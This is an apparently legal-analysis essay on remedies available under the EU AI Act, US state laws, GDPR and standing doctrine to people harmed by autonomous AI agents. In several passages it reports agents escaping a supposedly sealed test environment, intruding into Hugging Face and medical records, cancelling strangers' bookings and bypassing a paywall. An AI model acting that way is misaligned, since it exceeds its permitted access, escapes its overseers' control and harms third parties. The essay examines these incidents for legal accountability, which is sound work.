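In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions at Hugging Face and three other organisations. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under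 human direction’*, 2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings may follow in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and has not found that either company broke the Act.

The companies have a serious defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's report of the dispute. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said that the Act plainly does not cover testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat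 an escaped agent as one put into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act's wording supports Scannell. The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company means to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI believed it had sealed its test environment. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, because there is less reason to exempt laboratory tests once an experiment reaches other people's computers. Stanciuc also reports that the problem could be avoided by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, which would shift the argument from the escape to the precautions.

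If the Commission wins, the people whose accounts the agents entered will gain little directly. The Act gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a specific right to complain about its developer, but it gives no such right to third parties harmed by the model. They can complain under Article 85, and since the Omnibus the AI Office may act on such complaints about systems it supervises. If a national authority asks the office to look into one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will act, but individuals who complain have no such guarantee.

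The office can also end a case about an AI system by making the company's promises binding, without finding that the company broke the law. Those promises don't have to include anything for the people harmed. But the office must publish its decision and name the company, which may be the most useful part for a victim considering a lawsuit.

### Who enforces the American state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but several states have passed their own preventive laws. Under four prominent ones, the state's attorney general enforces the rules, and a harmed person cannot sue over a breach.

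California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public may report incidents to the state's emergency office. SB 53 also lets certain employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. Its drafters therefore accepted some private lawsuits, but they gave outsiders harmed by a model no right to sue.

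New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law creates no private right of action.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits building or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as to encourage people to harm themselves. Consumers can complain to the attorney general online. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing it. The intent requirement is probably a larger obstacle than the 60-day period when the harm involves an autonomous agent.

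Colorado comes closest to giving individuals rights they can use. It replaced its AI law in May 2026, and the new one, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It gives consumers notice, correction and human review when automated systems help make important decisions about them. But only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so a consumer whom a company ignores depends on the attorney general to act. Like Article 86, the law protects the person a decision is about.

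In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined what a person can do about a state's own AI systems. They collected 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state. They recorded which provisions were in force by 8 September 2026, and whether each one gave the affected person a right or only imposed a duty on an agency.

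No document in force was found to give a North Carolina benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was involved, challenge its role or have an error corrected. State policy requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but under its own terms it creates no enforceable right, so a claimant cannot use the policy to challenge an agency that fails to give notice.

This finding rests on a narrow sample. Of the 49 documents, 31 come from North Carolina and the other 18 states contribute one each, and Gaikwad and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a census of state law. The finding also concerns applicants for public assistance who face the state's AI, whose situation differs greatly from that of a stranger harmed by a private company's agent. These applicants can appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and the courts, whatever part AI played.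 They lack an additional right specific to AI, and the main practical difficulty is that people who don't know AI was involved have no reason to raise it on appeal.

North Carolina does let victims sue over one kind of AI harm. A 2024 law extended the state's rules on private images to realistic ones made with AI, and the person depicted can claim damages and have the image destroyed. Gaikwad and colleagues note that this harm has an intentional offender and a named victim. When an agent cancels a stranger's booking, there is a victim, but often nobody intended the harm.

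### The three test cases under the AI Act

If the *waitlist case* happened in the EU, the Act would exempt the user from the deployer's duties because he runs the agent at home for purely personal use. If the agent software is free and open-source, as OpenClaw is, most of the Act does not apply to it unless somebody offers it for a high-risk use, and booking gym classes isn't one. The model's developer has separate duties, but they concern large-scale risks, and a lost place in a queue is not one. The customer may complain under Article 85 but, if they get an answer, will probably be told that nobody broke the Act.

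If the developer had skipped a required safety test, the authority could fine it and make it run the test. This might protect the next customer, but the customer who lost the place would still be waiting for a class.

In the *crowding-out case*, the learner has no breach to report, because the users are private individuals and the driving-test centre does not use AI to make decisions about the learner. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe that agents may mostly benefit people with more resources, and that the Act deals with unequal access mainly through non-binding provisions. The learner would do better to ask the test centre to change how it releases appointments, for instance by drawing lots among everyone who applies on a given day.

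The *data-access case* looks equally unpromising under the AI Act, because nobody has made a decision about the stranger and an agent that searches for documents is probably not high-risk. The GDPR offers more. The stranger can complain to a data protection authority about the clinic or other body that held the medical records, since it had a duty to keep them secure. The authority must look into the complaint and report back, and a court can review its decision in full. (The GDPR also provides for compensation, though a claimant has to prove damage.)

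The Court of Justice has decided a similar case, C-768/21, involving a human rather than an AI agent. An employee of a German savings bank looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The employee confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, and the bank disciplined her but did not tell the customer, who found out and complained. The Hesse commissioner took no action against the bank. In September 2024 the Court held that an authority need not impose a fine or other measure for every breach if the organisation has already dealt with the problem and no further step is necessary. The stranger in the data-access case could likewise insist on a proper answer, but that answer might be that the clinic has since fixed its system.

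## When breaking a public rule gives a private claim

Like many other statutes, the AI Act does not specify whether someone harmed by a breach may sue the company that committed it. Suppose a law requires building owners to inspect their lifts every month and fines those who don't. An owner skips three inspections, the lift drops and a visitor breaks her leg. The law does not mention lawsuits, but she would like to rely on it to sue the owner.

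She might do so in two ways. She may sue over the breach itself, pointing to the missed inspections and the injury they caused. Or she may bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the missed inspections to prove that the owner was careless. Both depend on a breach, so neither helps the learner in the crowding-out case, where nobody broke a rule.

### How national courts decide

Under the first paragraph of section 823 of Germany's Civil Code, anyone who deliberately or carelessly injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the damage. This does not cover financial loss alone. The second paragraph extends the duty to anyone who breaks a law intended to protect another person, and it can cover financial loss alone if that law was meant to prevent it. The claimant always has to show fault, even if the law that was broken does not require it.

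The difficulty is knowing which laws are protective. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), Germany's highest civil court set out the conditions, known as the protective-purpose test:

- The legislature wanted the law, at least among other things, to protect individuals or a particular group against harm to a specific interest. The main aim may be a public one, but it is not enough that people happen to benefit when others obey the law.
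- The claimant belongs to that group, and the harm is the danger the law was supposed to prevent.
- A claim for damages makes sense alongside the rest of liability law.

The visitor with the broken leg should pass. A top-floor café that loses customers while the lift is out of order probably would not, because lift inspections exist to prevent injuries.

English courts call this kind of claim breach of statutory duty. In *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898), a boy at an ironworks lost part of his arm in a machine that his employer had failed to fence. The factory law provided only for a fine, but the Court of Appeal let him sue. Courts have since become more reluctant to allow such claims. Under *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995), a claimant has to show that Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and intended them to be able to sue. A statute that has its own means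 of enforcement usually weakens the claim. The harm must also be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. The sheep's owner lost because the pens were meant to stop the spread of disease.

In the United States, federal courts decide whether breaking a statute gives a private claim by looking at what Congress intended. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), a shareholder sued a steel company's directors over political advertising, relying on a criminal statute against corporate spending in federal elections. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It asked whether Congress passed the statute especially for people like the claimant, whether Congress showed any sign of wanting to create or deny a right to sue, whether such a right would fit the statute's purpose, and whether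 federal law traditionally leaves the subject to the states.

Later cases made Congress's intention decisive. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English, which she said broke a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that private people could not enforce the regulation, because Congress had not created a right to do so and a court could not create one just because it would be useful.

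State courts would apply their own tests, many borrowed from *Cort*, to the AI laws of California, New York, Texas and Colorado. Since those laws name the attorney general as enforcer, it is hard to argue that the legislatures also meant, without saying so, to let anyone harmed sue.

American claimants may still be able to use the breach of a statute to prove negligence. Under *negligence per se*, the breach itself counts as negligence, so the court need not ask what a reasonable person would have done. The statute must be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. This test is close to the German one. Some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh.

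Negligence per se does not require the legislature to have intended private lawsuits, so it can succeed where an implied right of action fails. Courts disagree about whether it applies when a statute expressly rules out private suits. It proves only that the defendant was careless, so the claimant still needs a kind of harm that negligence law compensates, usually an injury or damaged property.

### Four rulings of the EU Court of Justice

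A national court interpreting the AI Act must follow the Court of Justice, whose rulings on comparable laws have reached different conclusions.

In *Muñoz*, a Spanish grape grower found that rival traders were selling its variety, Superior Seedless, in Britain under names such as Coryn. EU regulations required the correct name. The grower complained several times to the British inspectorate, which did nothing, and then sued. According to 8 New Square's *Antonio Munoz y Cia SA v Frumar Ltd* (1999), a summary of the English case, DNA evidence proved the variety, but the High Court held that the breach gave competitors no right to sue.

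The Court of Justice's *Case C-253/00* (2002) reversed that result. EU regulations apply directly, and national courts must give them full effect. The judges reasoned that lawsuits by competitors would supplement the inspectors' work and discourage breaches that are often hard to detect. They did not ask whether the legislators had meant to give growers a right to sue.

Two years later, in *Peter Paul*, the Court of Justice ruled against savers who had lost money in a German bank and blamed poor supervision. They wanted the state to cover losses beyond the compensation they had already won. The preambles to several banking directives named protecting depositors as an aim, but the Court held that this aim gave them no right to good supervision, or to damages when supervision failed. No article granted such a right, and the savers had the minimum protection of a deposit-guarantee scheme.

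*Schmitt* (2017) arose from a fraud by PIP, a French company that filled some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had carried out the checks that EU law required before PIP could sell the implants. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, TÜV announced all eight of its visits in advance and never physically inspected an implant. Elisabeth Schmitt had her implants removed and, because PIP had gone bankrupt, sued TÜV for €40,000.

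The Court of Justice held that TÜV's checks were meant to protect patients, but that the medical devices directive gave patients no claim for damages and left that question to national law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call the distinction somewhat artificial, since the certifier had to protect patients who had no corresponding right under EU law if it failed. They also fault the Court for relying on *Peter Paul* without asking whether the directive could work properly if certifiers were not liable.

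Schmitt lost in Germany that June because the Bundesgerichtshof found that TÜV had not broken its duties. In the 2020 case, a health insurer wanted TÜV to pay €50,287.15 for replacement operations on 26 women. This time the court had to decide whether the German rules implementing the directive were protective, and it held that they were. The directive could therefore support a claim under German law, even though it gave patients none under EU law. One reason for the decision was that a certifier liable only to the manufacturer would have more to fear from being too strict than from being careless. The court awarded no damages and sent the case back for the lower court to establish whether TÜV had done anything wrong.

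In the Court of Justice's *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the buyer of a used diesel car argued that its software, which reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather and so increased pollution, was an illegal defeat device. The Bundesgerichtshof had considered that the ban on such devices did not protect buyers' financial interests. The Court of Justice agreed that the ban itself served the general aim of protecting the environment. But the rules on approving cars also require manufacturers to give each buyer a certificate that the car complies with EU law. The Court held that this created a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer, so member states had to give buyers a right to compensation if an illegal device caused them damage.

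The Bundesgerichtshof changed its position within months and allowed buyers to claim between 5% and 15% of the price. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports a later ruling that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because an authority approved the vehicle. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, official approval alone would not protect a developer from liability.

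These rulings differ partly in who the defendant was. The grower and the car buyer sued companies that had themselves broken market rules, whereas the savers and the patients sued someone who should have caught another company's misconduct. An AI developer that breaches its own duties looks more like the grape traders or Mercedes. The AI Act is also a regulation, like the grape rules, rather than a directive, which countries must first write into national law. But that difference cannot be decisive, because the car buyer relied partly on a directive.

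The relationship between the parties is weaker for a harmed stranger. The grower competed with the traders, and the car buyer was entitled to a certificate from Mercedes. The gym customer who loses a place has no comparable relationship with the developer of the agent's model.

### An AI Act duty under the German test

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to the AI Act is Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a two-part analysis from February 2025. It examines whether copyright holders could enforce Article 53 under German law. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting authors' opt-outs from data mining, and to publish a summary of their training content.

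Authors can already sue for copyright infringement, but copyright law generally applies only within a country's borders. Recital 106 of the AI Act extends the duty to respect reservations of rights to training anywhere in the world. If a developer used a photographer's pictures for training in California, the photographer might therefore have no claim under European copyright law, but could still have one for breach of the AI Act.

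The argument for such a claim has five premises, and a court could reject any of them.

*The AI Act leaves room for private claims.* Wolters Kluwer notes that the Act has no rule on damages and covers remedies in much less detail than the GDPR. Yet even with the GDPR's fuller remedies, the Court of Justice let competitors sue over GDPR breaches in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) finds that the Act's preventive duties do not exclude traditional claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

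The objection is that the legislators left damages out on purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence* contrasts the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which expressly provides compensation for breaches. The EU had passed that law only two years earlier, so it knew how to write such a clause. The European Copyright Society (ECS 2025) also stresses that the AI Act is public law with its own enforcement system, and wants the legislators to clarify how it fits with copyright law. The objection is strong against a right to damages under the AI Act itself, but weaker against a claim under section 823(2), because that section is one of the existing national remedies to which recital 170 refers victims.

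*The duty protects particular people.* Copyright belongs to individuals, and recital 107 names copyright holders among those whom the training summary required by Article 53 should help. But Stieper and Denga explain in *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act* that the Act began purely as a product-safety law and added copyright in response to public debate. Article 53 is therefore unusually favourable to the argument for a private claim. Most of the Act's duties refer more generally to health, safety and fundamental rights, and after *Peter Paul* a general aim is not enough to create a right under EU law.

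German law may allow such claims more readily, since the Bundesgerichtshof allowed patients to rely on rules meant to protect health. Someone physically injured because a provider ignored a known risk in a high-risk system would have a good argument for a claim. It would be harder to argue that the duties concerning large-scale risks from general-purpose models protect one person against a small loss.

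*Public authorities cannot enforce the duty well enough alone.* Wolters Kluwer doubts that authorities could keep track of every reservation and punish every relevant breach. The right to complain doesn't solve this, because the complaint goes to the same busy authority. *Muñoz* supports the argument, but on its own the argument would justify private claims under almost any rule, since almost any rule would be easier to enforce if more people could sue over it. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only after Wolters Kluwer published the analysis, and nobody yet knows how well it will use them.

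*A direct link connects the developer and the claimant.* Wolters Kluwer argues that a developer creates a kind of link with an author by ignoring the author's reservation. The comparison with *Mercedes-Benz* is loose, because Mercedes had to give the buyer a certificate, while the author addresses the reservation to everyone and the developer disregards it. Wolters Kluwer acknowledges that the Court's idea of a direct link remains unclear. A stranger harmed by an agent has neither a certificate nor a reservation. Providers of high-risk systems must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, but they keep it for the authorities.

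*Damages fit the rest of liability law.* The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects copyright, and according to Wolters Kluwer, damages would not conflict with copyright law's own remedies. A German court might be more cautious, because section 823(1) excludes most financial losses caused by carelessness, and that limit would have little effect if every breach of a technical duty allowed a claim under section 823(2). Damages would also be modest, because claimants could recover only their actual loss and not the licence fee that copyright law allows. An order to stop offering the model would be more valuable, but an author could no longer seek one once the developer had removed the work from the training data.

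Wolters Kluwer concludes that authors should be able to enforce both duties in Article 53. That reading of the law is plausible, but nearly every step depends on a connection with copyright that most victims of AI agents would not have.

### Competitors and associations as enforcers

Section 3a of Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition offers another route. The rationale is that a company that breaks the rules gains an unfair advantage over those that follow them. In *Lindenapotheke*, customers did not have to sue, because a pharmacist sued a rival who sold medicines through Amazon without the consent that data-protection law required for handling customers' health data.

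Competitors can ask a court to stop the unlawful practice, as can certain business associations, consumer associations and chambers of commerce. Wolters Kluwer suggests that authors might count as competitors, because they are active in the market for licences that developers need. Anyone entitled to sue could challenge a developer's treatment of all copyrighted works, whereas section 823(2) lets authors sue only over their own works.

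The broken rule must govern how companies behave in the market and serve, at least partly, the interests of market participants. A rule that only controls entry to the market does not count, which could exclude a duty to test a system before release. Wolters Kluwer argues that Article 53 qualifies because recital 106 mentions a level playing field among developers and the authorities monitor compliance continuously. It also cites a Cologne court that had already enforced a product-safety rule in this way.

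For a person harmed by an agent, the main attraction of section 3a is that somebody else can act. A consumer association with evidence of a breach could sue even if none of the victims knew about it. But the victims would get no money. German law lets consumers claim damages for some unfair practices and specifically excludes breaches of this kind. Associations can make a company that deliberately broke the rules give up its profits, but these go to the federal treasury. (California's Unfair Competition Law works differently and gives some harmed individuals a claim of their own.)

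### A lost place on the waiting list

In the waitlist case, suppose again that the model's developer skipped a legally required safety test. The customer could argue under section 823(2) that the test would have revealed the agent's tendency to try out cancellations. A German court would probably reject the claim because the duty to test was not meant to prevent missed gym classes. Even if the court accepted that the duty was protective, the customer would have no financial loss to recover. The preferred remedy in German law is to restore what the victim had, but the developer could not do so because it does not run the gym's waiting list.

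Section 823(2) also covers criminal laws, and Germany's Criminal Code forbids deleting or altering other people's data without authority. This fits what the agent did much better than a missed safety test does. But the offence requires intent, and the user did not expressly approve the cancellation. The law may also be meant to protect the gym or its software supplier, which control the booking data, rather than the customer whose name was on the list.

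American and English courts would probably reach the same result. In the United States, losing a place in a queue is not an injury that negligence law compensates, and negligence per se does not change that. In England, the customer would need to show that Parliament passed the statute to protect people like them and intended them to be able to enforce it. A general duty to test AI models would be unlikely to qualify.

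A German consumer association might have a better chance of getting a court to order the developer to carry out the test, if the court accepted that the duty governs market conduct. But such an order would help only later customers.

No court appears to have settled whether any duty in the AI Act protects individuals in the sense of section 823(2). A patient injured by a faulty AI system in a medical device would have a much stronger claim than the gym customer, because the Bundesgerichtshof has treated the rules on medical devices as protecting patients. But the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to such devices until August 2028.

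## Standing to sue, for oneself and for the public

A pedestrian who sees a lorry run a red light cannot sue the driver, because nothing happened to her. She lacks standing, which depends on the claimant's stake in the dispute. Whether someone has a claim is a separate question that depends on what the law forbids and whom it allows to sue. An American patient whose hospital leaks her records has an obvious stake, but HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, gives her no right to sue. Conversely, Congress may give people a right to sue, but federal courts may still turn them away because they haven't suffered the kind of injury that standing requires.

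### The federal test

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained what a claimant must show to bring one:

- *Injury.* The claimant has suffered a concrete harm, or will suffer one soon, and it affects them personally.
- *Causation.* The harm comes from what the defendant did, and not from the independent choice of somebody else.
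- *Redressability.* A court order would probably repair or prevent the harm.

A small injury can be enough for standing. The gym customer in the waitlist case lost a place that was worth something to them, so they would probably have standing to sue the user whose agent removed them. They would still need a law that gives them a claim.

The learner in the crowding-out case also has an injury, but would struggle to show causation and redressability if they sued one of the sixty users, because no single user's agent made the difference. The test centre would be a better defendant because it could change its booking system, but the learner would have to identify a law that the centre had broken.

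AI companies already use the injury requirement in their defence. OpenAI (2025) argued before a federal appeals court that the plaintiffs in a copyright case had alleged no concrete injury, and that harm to incentives does not count as one. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, see the same weakness in lawsuits that accuse AI companies of getting around websites' technical barriers. They are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, a firm that often defends large companies, but they are right that breach of a statute alone is not enough for standing, a point the Supreme Court settled in 2021.

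### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

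Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others whose files carried such an alert. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate, and it lets consumers claim money for deliberate breaches without proving a loss. A jury awarded Ramirez and the others about $7,300 each, just over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

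The two sides agreed that, during the seven months in question, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stated the rule as "No concrete harm, no standing" and compared the unsent files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

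The Court treats a harm as concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical injury and lost money qualify easily. Damage to reputation also qualifies, which is why the 1,853 succeeded. Congress may create new rights, but it cannot make something a harm merely by allowing people to sue over it.

The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. The Court answered that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to stop the conduct, but that a claim for damages requires more, such as proof that the risk came true or that knowing about it caused distress. Kavanaugh remarked that many of these people would first learn of their "injury" when they received a cheque for it. This reasoning makes it harder for victims of AI agents to claim damages, because many of them will not know what happened either.

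The class also complained that TransUnion had sent them information about the alerts in the wrong format. Only Ramirez had standing on those claims, because the class had not shown that any other member had even opened the letters.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined. He argued that courts had historically let people sue over violations of their private rights, even if they could show no further harm. He also warned that TransUnion's victory might be short-lived, because state courts do not have to follow federal standing rules and could hear the same claims.

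### An agent in a stranger's medical records

The stranger in the data-access case resembles the 6,332 class members in TransUnion, since nobody passed the information on. But TransUnion was entitled to hold its files, whereas the agent entered a system without permission. American courts have long allowed claims for intrusion upon seclusion, which covers someone who opens another person's letters or searches their safe, even if the intruder tells nobody. The Supreme Court included intrusion upon seclusion in its examples of traditional harms. The stranger could therefore argue that the injury was complete when the agent opened the records.

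The user would answer that no human saw anything, and a footnote in *TransUnion* supports this. The class had argued that TransUnion disclosed the alerts to the firm that printed its letters. The Court replied that even the cases the class cited generally required evidence that someone had "actually read and not merely processed" a document. An agent that opens medical records does more than a printer, because it has to work out what they say to decide whether it has found the right document. Whether that counts as reading is a new question for the courts.

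Federal appeals courts have disagreed about similar cases. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), hackers had obtained a former employee's social security number, and the court in New York let her sue although nobody had misused it. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), a debt collector had sent a mailing company details of a man's debt for his son's medical treatment. The court in Atlanta found no standing because the information had not reached the public. The stranger would probably have a fair chance in New York but a poor one in Atlanta. Either court would require evidence that the agent was likely to come back before issuing an order against future access.

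A state court may be a better choice. California's medical privacy law lets patients claim $1,000 from anyone who negligently releases their records, without proving any loss. But in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), after a thief stole a computer holding the records of about four million patients, a California appeals court rejected the patients' claims because nobody alleged that an unauthorised person had looked at them. Unlike those patients, the stranger has a log that shows the access. The hospital would presumably argue that software is not a person and does not view records.

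### Worry and annoyance under the GDPR

In Europe, the stranger would have little trouble getting into court, since the GDPR gives people rights over their own data. The dispute would be over whether the stranger had suffered damage. Article 82 provides compensation for "material or non-material damage", and the EU Court of Justice has spent several years clarifying what counts as non-material damage.

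The case law began in May 2023 with *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and it linked one man to a party he did not want to be associated with. It did not share the guess with anyone. He claimed €1,000 because he felt offended and exposed. The Court held that a breach of the GDPR entitles someone to compensation only if it caused them damage. But the damage need not reach any level of seriousness, so national courts may not dismiss a claim merely because the upset was minor.

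Later rulings dealt with whether fear of data misuse counts as damage. After hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held in December 2023 that it can, if a national court finds the fear well founded (C-340/21). A few weeks later, the Court decided *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), which comes closest to the data-access case. Staff at a German electronics shop had mistakenly given a customer another man's appliance, along with documents listing that man's income and bank details. An employee got everything back within half an hour, and nobody had read the documents. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse gives no right to compensation.

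If the agent kept no copy and no human saw the records, a court might reject the stranger's claim for the same reason. But the shop customer knew within half an hour that his papers were safe, whereas the stranger may wait months after finding the agent in an access log to learn whether the developer stored what it read. In September 2025, the Court accepted in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23) that feelings such as worry and annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

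Courts tend to award little. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof ruled that losing control of one's data is damage even without misuse or fear of it, and suggested about €100. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the English Court of Appeal revived the claims of hundreds of police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. Most could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes, but they still have to show that they had good reason to fear misuse. A German stranger might receive €100 for an intrusion that a federal court in Atlanta would refuse to consider. Few people would sue for €100 on their own. The clinic or other organisation that held the records can also escape liability if it proves it was in no way responsible for the damage.

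### Associations that sue for other people

Organisations can more easily detect harm from AI agents and pay for a lawsuit than individuals can. In US federal courts, an association may sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing and the case fits the association's purpose. It may also sue over an injury to itself. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord told Black applicants that no flats were available while offering flats to white applicants. A fair-housing group had standing because the lies interfered with its work advising people looking for homes.

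For decades, campaign groups relied on *Havens* to argue that they had standing whenever they spent money in response to someone's misconduct. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations had challenged rules that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe it, and the Court unanimously found their predictions of harm to themselves too speculative. The associations said they had paid for studies and public campaigns about the drug's risks, but the Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" and called *Havens* an unusual case. It accepted that this might leave nobody able to challenge the rules in court.

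Two months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had taken almost the opposite view in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. An association of more than 2,000 older women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and so exposing them to dangerous heatwaves. To have standing, an individual had to show that climate change affected her with particular intensity and that she urgently needed protection, and none of the four did. But the association had standing, even though its members might not have had it individually, because it was lawfully established, existed to protect people from the effects of climate change, and could genuinely represent them. The Court also found that Switzerland had violated the women's right to respect for private and family life.

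The courts differed partly because the Strasbourg court feared a flood of cases, while the American court worried more about judges taking over decisions that belong to elected politicians. If the four women could sue, so could nearly everyone in Europe, and the Strasbourg court saw associations as a way to hear the issue without admitting millions of individual cases. An association of learner drivers might try the same reasoning in the crowding-out case, where the harm is also spread thinly over many people, but it would probably fail. The Strasbourg court tied its rule to the special features of climate change, it hears cases against states and not companies, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect access to driving tests.

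The European Convention on Human Rights protects medical records. In *I. v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had looked at her hospital file, but she could not prove it in the Finnish courts because the hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations. The European Court held that Finland had failed to protect her privacy. She did not need an association to bring the case because the records were her own. A patient whose clinic gave an AI agent access to its records and kept no proper log might have a similar case against the state.

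An organisation can also act for people who ask it to. Before Britain's 2024 election, more than 11,600 people used a tool built by the Good Law Project, a campaign group, to ask political parties what data they held about them. According to Solicitors Journal's *Good Law Project v Reform UK*, only Reform UK failed to deal with the requests adequately. The judgment, *GLP v Reform* (2026), records that the group sued for 51 of these people under Article 80 of the UK GDPR, which allows suitable bodies to represent them. Reform UK asked the High Court to throw the case out, arguing that the group did not qualify. The judge refused because the group arguably does, and left the question for trial. The case matters for people harmed by AI agents because such requests are one of the few ways to find out who holds data about them, although the group could sue only because 51 people knew enough to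 instruct it.

### Four nonprofits against the AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued on behalf of the public, asking a state court in San Francisco to stop the development of more capable AI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing seven legal entities across Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

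Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for, including the breach of Hugging Face, the Medicare intrusion in Australia, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The nonprofits also quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

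The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build ever better versions of themselves
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
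- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers
- putting AI into use that its developers may lose control of

The nonprofits argue that this conduct is also a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they rely on past incidents and potential future harm. Under California law, a private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way. The nonprofits may hope to avoid that condition by presenting the nuisance as an unfair business practice.

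The nonprofits want two court orders, described in EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from using AI to autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable systems. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no response from any defendant and no ruling.

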